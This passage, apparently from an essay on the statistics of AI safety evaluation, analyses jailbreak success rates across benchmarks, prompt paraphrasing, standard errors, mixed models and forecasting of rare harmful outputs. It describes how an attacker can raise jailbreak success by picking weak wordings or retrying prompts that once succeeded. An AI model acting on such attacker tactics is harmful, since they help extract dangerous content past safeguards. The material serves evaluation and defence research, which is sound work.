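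If wording matters this much, p depends on whether "one prompt" means a goal or a specific wording of it. Suppose a goal has 25 equally common wordings, 24 with p = 0.0002 and one with p = 0.45. Averaged over wordings, the goal's p is 0.018, but no single wording has a p near that value.

The choice affects predictions about repeated attempts. A user who picks a wording at random has a 1.8% chance of getting a harmful response on the first attempt. If they send that same wording 100 times, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 6%, and most of that is the chance that they picked the weak wording. If they instead pick a new wording at random for each of the 100 attempts, the chance is 84%.

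A developer's claim that a model refuses requests for a certain kind of help is about the goal, so a test of that claim should use many wordings of each goal. In this example, a test with one wording per goal would probably miss the weak wording, however many responses it included. To find out whether a software update changed the model's behaviour, an evaluator may do better to keep the exact text fixed, because new wordings would add variation unrelated to the update.

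### Success rates by category of harm

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on ten requests written for each of 16 categories based on AI providers' usage policies. It also tested each request without a jailbreak. The overall success rates for these plain requests, which Chouldechova and colleagues cite, ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna-7B. In some categories, including Adult Content and AI Usage Disclosure, the rate reached 80% to 94%. If each request got one response, a single model's rate in a category would be a multiple of 10%, so the 94% is presumably an average over several models.

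An overall rate of 31% or 52% doesn't describe every category. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of the requests weren't harmful, so a high rate in one category doesn't necessarily show that the models had almost no protection against that kind of harm. The adult category, for example, included a question about how creators manage their online presence, as well as the one about dating apps.

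They examined each of the ten requests in the Political Activities category because Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded there more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Under the policy probably in force at the time, answering one request would have been a clear violation, answering seven would have been borderline, and answering two would clearly have been allowed. Many of the requests only asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a candidate or an audience. One omitted the word "political", and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing question. Llama 3 refused the request whose answer would have been a clear violation, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

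The scoring rule in *JailbreakRadar* also makes success easier. A response that declines to help against a particular target but offers useful general advice on the prohibited act counts as a successful jailbreak. So the high rates in some categories reflect a high p according to the judge, but this may be due to the requests and the rule rather than a weak safeguard.

Even when all the requests are harmful, success rates are hard to compare across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If the requests in each category were a random sample of what users send, the rates would at least show which kind of misuse succeeds more often in practice, but they don't show this when researchers write the requests themselves.

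Using the same rule to select requests in every category can reduce the differences in difficulty between categories. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe a test from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They sent about 12,000 candidate requests to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. From the requests left in each of 11 categories, they took the 75 that the most models had handled safely, and two people chose 24 of these. Where a category had plenty of candidates, the rule would have favoured requests on which exactly two of the 12 models had failed, which makes the categories more alike. However, it also makes a category's rate a poor guide to the rate for ordinary requests of that kind.

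The benchmark then compared the plain requests with versions transformed by eleven jailbreaks, on eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, with the largest increases for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. The average rise was 7.57 points, but it was about 21 points for the three models with up to 31 billion parameters. If all eight models have equal weight, the five larger ones averaged almost no change. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. MLCommons didn't publish each model's results by category, because its judge made too many errors and each category had only 24 original requests.

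Even an average over categories depends on a choice of weights. Suppose a test has 90 requests in one category, with a success rate of 10%, and 10 requests in another, with a rate of 90%. The average is 18% if every request has equal weight and 50% if every category does. Either average is right only if its weights suit the question.

### What an attacker knows

An attacker may be able to guess which prompts are weak from their category or wording, or from results on another model. Suppose a fifth of prompts have p = 0.9 and the rest have p = 0.025. The average is

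0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.20.

Now suppose the attacker has a signal that flags 80% of the weak prompts and 10% of the others. It flags 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all prompts correctly and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% wrongly, or 24% in total. The success rate on flagged prompts is therefore

(0.16 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.025) / 0.24 = 0.61.

An attacker who sends only flagged prompts succeeds about 61% of the time, three times the average, while the success rate on unflagged prompts is 7%. The model, the attack and every p are the same, and only the set of prompts in the average has changed.

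In general, if f is the chance that the signal flags a prompt,

success rate on flagged prompts = μ + (covariance of p and f) / (mean of f).

If every prompt had p = 0.2, the covariance would be zero and no signal could help. The signal must also be reasonably specific. If it flagged 30% of the strong prompts instead of 10%, the success rate on flagged prompts would fall to 37.5%.

An attacker can select prompts with a higher chance of success by trying each one once and keeping those that succeed. In this example, a prompt that succeeded once will succeed on the next attempt 81% of the time. If every prompt had p = 0.2, the next attempt would still succeed only 20% of the time.

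An attacker with a single fixed goal can select among wordings of the request in the same way, and the paraphrase experiment suggests that success rates may differ enough between wordings to make this worthwhile. A developer could use the same signal to concentrate extra checks on the flagged prompts, which make up 24% of the set but account for 73% of the successes.

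## Test prompts as a fixed set or as a random sample

The uncertainty in an averaged success rate depends on which prompts the rate is meant to describe. Suppose a regulator publishes a closed list of 100 requests that a model must refuse, and a developer tests all 100. The developer wants the fixed-set rate, since no other prompts matter. But if the developer claims that the model refuses all requests of that kind, the 100 prompts are only a sample, and another 100 might have given a different result. The developer then needs the population rate, which has a wider margin of error unless every prompt has the same chance of success, p.

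### Two standard errors for the same number

An estimate's standard error is its standard deviation over imagined repetitions of the test. In a large test, the estimate falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time.

Suppose an evaluator makes m independent attempts on each of n prompts and reports the share of all nm attempts that succeed. One attempt on prompt i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), so the average of m attempts has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/m. The variance of the overall average is the sum of these n variances divided by n². If every repetition uses the same prompts, nothing else varies, and

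fixed-set variance = W / (nm),

where W is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) over the prompts.

For the population rate, each repetition starts with a new random draw of n prompts. The mean of p over the drawn prompts then varies too, with variance B/n, where B is the between-prompt variance in the population. The two parts add up:

population variance = B/n + W / (nm).

The standard errors are the square roots of the variances. The table uses 100 prompts with ten attempts each. For the population rate, each set represents a population with the same mix of success probabilities.

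| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt variance, W | 0.16 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Between-prompt variance, B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Standard error of the fixed-set rate | 1.3 points | 0 | 1.1 points |
| Standard error of the population rate | 1.3 points | 4.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Standard error if all 1,000 attempts count as independent | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

In set B, 20% is exactly right for the 100 tested prompts, but as an estimate for the population it has a 95% interval of about 12% to 28%. More attempts per prompt would not narrow that interval, because they only reduce W/(nm). The last row shows the effect of counting repeated answers to one question as independent draws, a common mistake that Miller warns against. It makes the population interval for set B less than a third as wide as it should be.

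The evaluator can estimate both standard errors from the share of successes on each prompt. For the population rate, the sample variance of the n shares, divided by n, estimates the squared standard error. The spread of the shares already includes both parts of the variance. For the fixed-set rate, the average of share × (1 − share) / (m − 1) over the prompts, divided by n, estimates the squared standard error. This requires at least two attempts per prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the usual formula √(μ(1 − μ)/n) estimates the standard error of the population rate, but it is too large for the fixed-set rate unless all prompts have the same p.

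Many evaluators are somewhere in between, because they test a random selection from a longer list. If the list has N prompts, the variance of the estimate for the whole list is approximately

(1 − n/N) × B/n + W / (nm).

Testing the whole list (n = N) makes the first term zero, and the formula approaches the population formula as the list gets longer. For a list of 200 prompts like those in set B, testing a random 100 gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

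Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to reduce the error, even though this removes most of the within-prompt variance. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions whose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1 and B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. This turns something like set A into set B, and repeated attempts can no longer improve the estimate. The mean can also shift. If p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean is 2/3 at normal temperature and 3/4 at zero. When the answer is a single word or letter, Miller suggests reading its probability directly from the model, which gives p_i without any sampling.

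All these formulas are less reliable in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual interval has zero width when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the rule of two standard errors.) If an attack is tried once on each of 100 prompts and always fails, the usual interval for the population rate runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval, an older formula that they recommend, runs from 0% to 3.7%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

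### From nouns and verbs to GPT-4

Psychologists who study language ran into the same problem. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. Suppose people do some task, such as spelling, equally well with nouns and verbs. One researcher picks a few nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that nouns are easier. Another picks different words and finds that verbs are easier. Each result is statistically significant and would probably hold up with new participants, because it is true of the words tested. But both researchers are wrong about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the researchers treat a sample of words as the whole language.

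The words correspond to prompts and the participants, roughly, to repeated attempts. Testing more people shrinks W/(nm) but does nothing to B/n.

Clark proposed a test, min-F′, that allows for chance in the choice of both people and words. According to Barr, Levy and colleagues in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013), many researchers thought it too strict, and it became customary to run one test for people and another for words and require both to be significant. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), found that either test, used alone, produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

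Ball and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, applied Clark's argument to claims about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They gave it randomly generated lists of two words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times the first word appeared. Each condition used 500 new lists. For lists of 20 words, the share of correct answers was:

- 48.2% when the question came before the list
- 76.2% when a slightly reworded question came after the list
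- 29.6% with the original wording but with "airedale" and "aspidistra" as the two words
- 30.8% with the original wording and words, when "mango" made up about 70% of the list instead of half

The usual 95% margin for the first figure is 4.4 points either way, far less than the differences between conditions. That margin is valid for other random lists with the same wording and words, because the researchers drew the lists at random from a defined population. It doesn't extend to other wordings or words, so Ball and colleagues call it a lower bound on the uncertainty in a claim like "GPT-4 can count".

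Increasing the number of lists to 5,000 would not help estimate the average over all wordings, because there would still be only two wordings. If those two are treated as a random sample, their results of 48.2% and 76.2% give a standard 95% interval for that average that is wider than the range from 0% to 100%. Newer models probably count much better, but an evaluator who tests one wording still has no evidence about others.

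### NIST's comparison of the two rates

Keller and colleagues brought the distinction to AI benchmarks in a February 2026 report, NIST AI 800-3. They evaluated 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares three ways of calculating intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. For benchmark accuracy (the fixed-set rate), it gave much wider intervals than a method that uses repeated trials on each question. For generalized accuracy (the population rate), the simplest method was valid but gave the widest intervals. The repeated-trials method gave narrower ones, and a mixed model, explained below, gave the narrowest. All three methods gave similar estimates of accuracy.

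The formulas above explain the first part of this pattern. For set C, one attempt on each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the population rate. Ten attempts per prompt reduce it to 2.3 points, and the standard error for the fixed-set rate is then 1.1 points.

Some pairs of models had significantly different benchmark accuracy but not significantly different generalized accuracy. For these pairs, the same data support the conclusion that one model was better on these questions, but not that it would be better on similar ones. A claim that one model "significantly" beats another is therefore incomplete if it doesn't specify which accuracy was compared.

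NIST also found that a group of the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", a model answers word problems about a small table of data, and in "Formal Fallacies" it decides whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results on the penguin task were more consistent for any one question but differed more between questions, so that task is closer to set B and the logic task is closer to set A.

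Both tasks have an average success rate of 83%, so the total variance of one answer is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14 in each. Suppose differences between questions account for 0.10 of this in the penguin task and 0.04 in the logic task. With 100 questions and ten attempts on each, the standard error of the population rate would be 3.2 points for penguins and 2.2 for logic. The order reverses for the fixed-set rate, whose standard error would be 0.6 points for penguins and 1.0 for logic.

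### How a mixed model works

The models in the NIST report are generalized linear mixed models, which describe the whole population of prompts by a curve with a few parameters instead of estimating each p separately.

The calculation starts by moving p to a scale with no upper or lower limit. The logit of p is

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

It is 0 when p = 0.5, about 2.2 when p = 0.9 and about −2.2 when p = 0.1. The model then assumes that

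logit(p_i) = β + u_i,

where β is the same for every prompt and u_i is a random draw from a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and variance σ². Statisticians call β a fixed effect and u_i a random effect, and a model with both is "mixed". As Barr and colleagues explain, the aim is to estimate the distribution of the random effects, since a repeat of the experiment would involve different ones.

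Given p_i, the number of successes in m attempts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated coin tosses. A computer searches for the values of β and σ that make the observed counts most likely, averaging each prompt's likelihood over all possible values of u_i.

The last step is to recover the population rate, and it is easy to get wrong. Converting β back to a probability gives the p of the middle prompt, which can be far from the average. The population rate is the average of p over the whole curve,

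μ = ∫ f(u) / (1 + e^(−(β + u))) du,

where f is the normal density with variance σ². An evaluator can calculate it by drawing many values of u, converting each β + u to a probability and averaging the results. With β = −2.5 and σ = 2.5, the middle prompt has p = 7.6%, but the population rate is about 21%, because the prompts far above the middle add more to the average than those far below it take away. Repeating the calculation for other plausible values of β and σ gives an interval.

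Comparisons need the same care. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for instance, fits mixed models with a random effect for each prompt and reports odds ratios. The odds are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio from such a model describes the change on any one prompt, not the change in the average. Suppose a safeguard lowers β from −2.5 to −3.5 in the example, which multiplies the odds on every prompt by 0.37. Multiplying the odds of the 21% average by 0.37 gives about 9%, but the correct new average, taken over the curve, is about 13%.

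The statistical model relies on assumptions, but it gives narrower intervals and estimates how hard each question is. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially difficult for the 22 AI models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. An unexpectedly difficult question may have a wrong answer key, so evaluators can use these estimates to decide which questions to check.

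### When some prompts never succeed

The mixed model assumes that the evaluator drew the prompts at random, that attempts on a prompt are independent with the same p, and that the logits are normally distributed. A subset of prompts with near-zero success rates fits the last assumption poorly. The model excludes prompts that can never succeed, because the logit of 0 is minus infinity. The beta-binomial model also excludes them.

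Set B is the most extreme case. After ten attempts on each prompt, twenty prompts have ten successes and eighty have none. A larger σ always fits these counts better, because it pushes more of the prompts' chances of success towards 0 or 1, so there is no best finite value. The software will either fail to converge or stop at an arbitrarily large number.

In set C, half the prompts have p = 0 and the rest have p = 0.4. Fitting the model to the expected counts from ten attempts per prompt gives β ≈ −2.3 and σ ≈ 2.0. The table compares the fitted curve with the true values.

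| | Truth in set C | Fitted mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged success rate | 20% | 19% |
| Prompts with p below 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| Prompts with p above 0.5 | 0% | 13% |
| Any-of-100 rate | 50% | 89% |
| Prompts with exactly one success in ten attempts | 2% | 19% |

The average is nearly right, so the model may still be adequate for an evaluator who only wants the population rate. But the rest of the distribution is badly wrong. Fitting the prompts with no successes spreads the curve out, so the model predicts prompts with a high p that don't exist and gives the immune prompts a small chance of success.

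An evaluator could find this out by comparing predicted and observed counts, as in the last row. In a test of 100 prompts, the model predicts that about nineteen will have exactly one success, but only about two would. This comparison takes little effort, and NIST lists the ability to check assumptions among the advantages of mixed models.

Feng and colleagues describe repairing the beta-binomial model by adding a separate share π of prompts with p = 0, and the same repair works here. With π = 0.5 and σ = 0, the repaired model fits set C perfectly, and ten attempts are enough to estimate π because the other prompts nearly always succeed at least once. If the other prompts had a very small p, π would be as hard to estimate as it is in the beta-binomial model.

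### Prompts that come in groups

Prompts often come in related groups. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a safety test may include many paraphrases of one request. If a model does well on one prompt in a group, it will probably do well on the others, so each additional prompt from that group provides less information about the population than an unrelated prompt would.

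For groups of equal size, the variance of the average is the variance for unrelated questions multiplied by

1 + (g − 1) × ρ,

where g is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same group. Repeated attempts on one prompt are themselves a group, with ρ = B / (B + W). In set C, ρ is 0.25, so with ten attempts per prompt the variance is 3.25 times what it would be for 1,000 unrelated attempts. This again gives the 2.3 points in the first table.

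Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of these correlations from the data and work for groups of different sizes. He calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What forms a group | Standard error ignoring groups | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
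| MGSM | Translations of one maths question | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the correct margin of error is three times as wide as the simple one. If each MGSM question appears in ten languages, the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, attributes the threefold increase to sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller measured it for different questions about the same passage.

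Whether to account for the grouping of related prompts depends on the claim. Angell and colleagues used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, for a total of 7,725 prompts. If the claim is about harmful requests in general, these prompts provide as much information as somewhere between 309 and 7,725 unrelated prompts, depending on how similar the results are within each request. A claim about only those 7,725 texts needs no correction for grouping, because every repetition of the evaluation would use the same texts.

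Clustered standard errors also need many groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests, neither simple nor clustered intervals contained the true value as often as they should. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian method in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Mixed models can account for groups with an additional random effect. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) includes a random effect for each of 428 test items and for each of the nine subtests they belong to. Nine subtests provide little information about how much subtests vary in general.

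### Comparing models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, some of the randomness from choosing the prompts cancels out of the comparison, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the models on each prompt and finding the standard error of those differences. The uncertainty from the choice of prompts then depends on how much the difference in p varies between prompts, not on the size of B for either model by itself. If a safeguard lowers p by exactly 0.1 on every prompt, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty to the estimated improvement, however much p itself varies.

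Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends this approach to any number of models. He writes the score of model j on question i as

s_ij = μ + α_j + δ_i + γ_ij,

where α_j is how far the model is from the average of all the models, δ_i is the question's effect on every model, and γ_ij is everything else. With two models, this gives the same result as Miller's paired comparison. For grouped questions, he adds a random effect for each group.

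He applied the method to six small open models that had answered the same 1,497 questions, drawn at random from the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 academic subjects. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly at the 5% level, but only three did after he corrected for making 15 comparisons. Each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. In his simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one difference 19% of the time.

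Leaving out a random effect can undo the benefit of using the same questions. When Mandujano Reyes included an effect for subject but not for individual questions, the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired tests. He also warns that when grouping is weak and scores are 0 or 1, the software may estimate the variance between groups as exactly zero. The fitted model then has no group effect, which is easy to miss.

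Leaving a source of variation out of the model can also make results look too certain. Barr and colleagues show that a mixed model can produce very high rates of false positives if it lets the overall level vary between items but assumes that an effect is the same size on every item. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model of this kind to compare human and AI reviews of scientific papers, assuming that the gap between reviewers is the same for every paper. The difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 was barely significant in a paired comparison by paper (p = 0.046) but highly significant in the mixed model (p < 0.001). The paper's explanation is that analysing individual review comments gives more statistical power. That may be right, but the mixed model would also overstate the certainty if the gap varies from paper to paper.

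### Prompts that nobody drew at random

The population formula assumes a random draw, but most benchmark authors write their prompts, collect them from earlier benchmarks or, like MLCommons, keep those that pass a filter. Because these prompts aren't drawn at random, it is fair to ask what the "population" is and whether a standard error for it means anything.

Psycholinguists raised a similar objection to Clark. According to seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that researchers often don't choose test words at random. They match the words between conditions for properties that affect difficulty, or use the same words in every condition and rotate them among participants. Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that the ordinary test across participants is enough if researchers do this carefully. The equivalent in AI evaluation is to give every model the same prompts.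 This makes a comparison fairer, but it can't show that the difference between models would be the same on other prompts.

One reply is that evaluators who reject the idea of a population must also give up claims about one. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni makes this argument against Daniël Lakens, who had argued that scientists test theories by deduction and need not generalise from their samples. In *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, Yarkoni replies that anyone who uses inferential statistics is already generalising. Applied to AI, this means that evaluators with a hand-picked set can report the fixed-set rate with its own standard error, provided they claim nothing about other prompts. Few readers care about 100 particular prompts, though, unless a regulator has listed them.

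The two aims are easy to mix. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes its target as a difference on a fixed set of items, but computes some of its intervals by resampling the items, as if each repetition would use new ones. Such intervals are suited to conclusions about a population of items and will usually be wider than a fixed set requires.

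Evaluators can also actually draw their prompts at random. Ball and colleagues generated their lists at random, and Mandujano Reyes sampled from a complete pool of questions. A developer could draw from a log of user requests. The interval is then valid for a clearly defined pool. Bowyer and colleagues add that a large benchmark made up of different tasks isn't a sample from one population, so each task needs its own analysis, often with few questions. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

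When prompts can't be drawn at random, the population standard error is still useful as an approximate minimum for the uncertainty. It shows how much the result would vary even if the prompts were as good as a random sample. Biased selection adds error that the formula doesn't include, and adding more prompts chosen the same way doesn't reduce it. For example, if a developer trains a model to refuse the prompts on a public list, the fixed-set rate is still correct for that list, but the list no longer represents other requests.

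How an evaluator accesses the model can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat websites and the programming interfaces (APIs) that most evaluators use. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs, although the researchers could match the underlying models only approximately. A test of 10,000 unrelated prompts through an API would have a standard error of at most half a point, but the result could still be several points too high for people who use the website.

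## Measuring the worst prompts and forecasting rare failures

Several measures describe the prompts on which a system fails most often. They depend on a small part of the data, so chance affects them more than it affects an average. Some failures are too rare to appear in a test, so evaluators can only forecast them.

### Measures of the worst prompts

Suppose a test has 20 harmful requests in three groups:

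- ten about fraud, one with p = 0.9, one with p = 0.6 and eight with p = 0
- four about weapons, with p = 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2
- six about harassment, all with p = 0.2

The averaged success rate is 20%. The table compares this mixed set with one in which all 20 prompts have p = 0.2.

| Measure | Question | Mixed set | Every p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | How often does a random prompt succeed? | 20% | 20% |
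| Maximum | How often does the attacker's best prompt succeed? | 90% | 20% |
| 90th percentile | What is the highest p once the worst tenth is set aside? | 40% | 20% |
| Mean of the worst tenth | How bad are the worst prompts on average? | 75% | 20% |
| Worst group's average | How often does the weakest category fail? | 32.5% (weapons) | 20% |
| Share of prompts with p above 0.5 | How many prompts usually succeed? | 10% | 0% |
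| Chance of any success, sending each prompt once | Will there be a failure at all? | 99.8% | 98.8% |

The prompt with the highest p is about fraud, but the weapons prompts are the weakest group. A developer who looked only at the maximum would start with fraud and might overlook weapons.

The 90th percentile, which financial analysts call value at risk, doesn't depend on how bad the prompts above it are. If p rose to 1 for the top two prompts, the 90th percentile would still be 40%, but the mean of the worst tenth would rise from 75% to 100%. That mean is an example of conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *SHARP* (2026), a method for assessing social harms from language models, uses the CVaR of a risk score over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure.

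*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the average, the percentile and CVaR as one family, because each is a weighted average of percentiles. The ordinary average weights all percentiles equally, while CVaR weights only those above a cutoff, also equally. An evaluator can therefore move gradually from the average to the maximum by raising the cutoff so that fewer prompts are included.

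Published definitions of CVaR can give different values on a small test. The formula in *SHARP* averages over every prompt at or above the percentile. In the mixed set, two prompts are exactly at the 90th percentile, so that formula averages over four prompts instead of two and gives 57.5%, while the weighted average of percentiles gives 75%.

There is also no settled rule for how large a share of prompts to include. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a model to work at different CVaR levels, leaves that choice open. It also suggests using CVaR to average the worst responses to each prompt instead of the worst prompts. With yes-or-no verdicts, averaging the worst tenth of responses gives the same score to every prompt with p of at least 0.1, because those responses are all failures.

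Jones and colleagues use three measures for n queries drawn at random from those a deployed system will receive. Worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with p above a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one response.

If the queries are independent random draws, the expected aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − μ)^n, which depends on the average of p but not on its spread. A very small average is hard to measure, however. Suppose one query in 100,000 has p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0. Then μ is 5 in a million, and at least one failure in a million queries is 99% likely. But a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, in which case the evaluator would estimate both μ and the aggregate risk as zero.

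### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of many future queries from the highest p in a much smaller test. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, from −1.5 at p = 0.01 to 0.4 at p = 0.5 and 2.3 at p = 0.9.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of all queries that would score higher than each one. For the i-th highest, this is about i/(m + 1).
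3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The forecast score for the worst of n queries is −(log n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts it back to a probability.

For example, suppose the line gives p = 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and p = 1% for the worst in 1,000. Under this method, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is two-thirds in this case. The forecast is therefore 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. If p kept growing tenfold instead, the forecasts would be 10% and 100%.

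The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families. For one of these, the Gumbel family, log S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument that their scores should belong to this family, so the main evidence for the method is how well it predicts.

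The researchers' main test used ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out dangerous information. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key term of the answer. They then forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

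The researchers compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten. An error of 1 in the table means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average error, line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

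The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The log-normal baseline underestimated the worst-query risk in 72% of cases. The line did so in 34%, so its errors were more often overestimates.

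### What stood in for harm

None of these probabilities measured whether a model gave working instructions. Jones and colleagues used three proxies:

- the probability of one exact sentence that contains the dangerous information
- the probability of a key term in that sentence, given the words before it
- the share of sampled responses that contain the key term anywhere

The first two proxies take little compute, because an evaluator with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate them without sampling any responses. The results for worst-query and aggregate risk used the first, and those for behaviour frequency used the second. The first may be far smaller than the probability of harm, because a model can express the same information in many other sentences. The second assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. The third allows for other wordings,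 but it would also count a refusal or a wrong answer that mentioned the term.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used the third proxy. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries per topic. They included only topics where no query in an initial sample had reached p = 0.5. The method's average error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. When a later query exceeded p = 0.5, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

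This is better evidence for practical use, although the probabilities were larger and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries. The researchers also estimated p the same way for the test and deployment queries. If luck inflated the highest estimates in both sets, the forecast could match the result and still be too high.

### Why a forecast can be too low

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It forecast the highest probability, across the deployment prompts, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low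 by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. One is random and usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 would exceed the highest score in a test of 1,000, but the true figure, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. The line therefore makes high scores look more common than they are. The forecast may also be too high or too low if the true relationship bends away from a straight line at high scores.

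For a safety evaluator, the most troubling cause of forecast error is a kind of query missing from the test. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a wording that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of missing this wording, in which case the forecast describes only the other queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries would include about twenty with the bad wording. Such gaps are plausible because paraphrases can change p by orders of magnitude, and no method that uses only the common queries can reliably fill them.

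Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test and a large deployment, and use the forecast error as a training signal. This reduced the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 and 60 in two simple environments, a game in which a language model must not reveal a password and a grid with rare traps. But the training set has to include examples of the rare failures, so the method doesn't help with kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

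### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasts like these require an estimate of p for each test query, and ordinary sampling is slow when p is small. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as 10^(−9), where an evaluator would need to sample a billion responses to expect one success.

The weighted sampling that Angell and colleagues used for paraphrases in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* needs far fewer. It is called importance sampling, and its estimate from k responses by the altered, less cautious model, x_1 to x_k, is

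p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x_j) × P(x_j) / Q(x_j).

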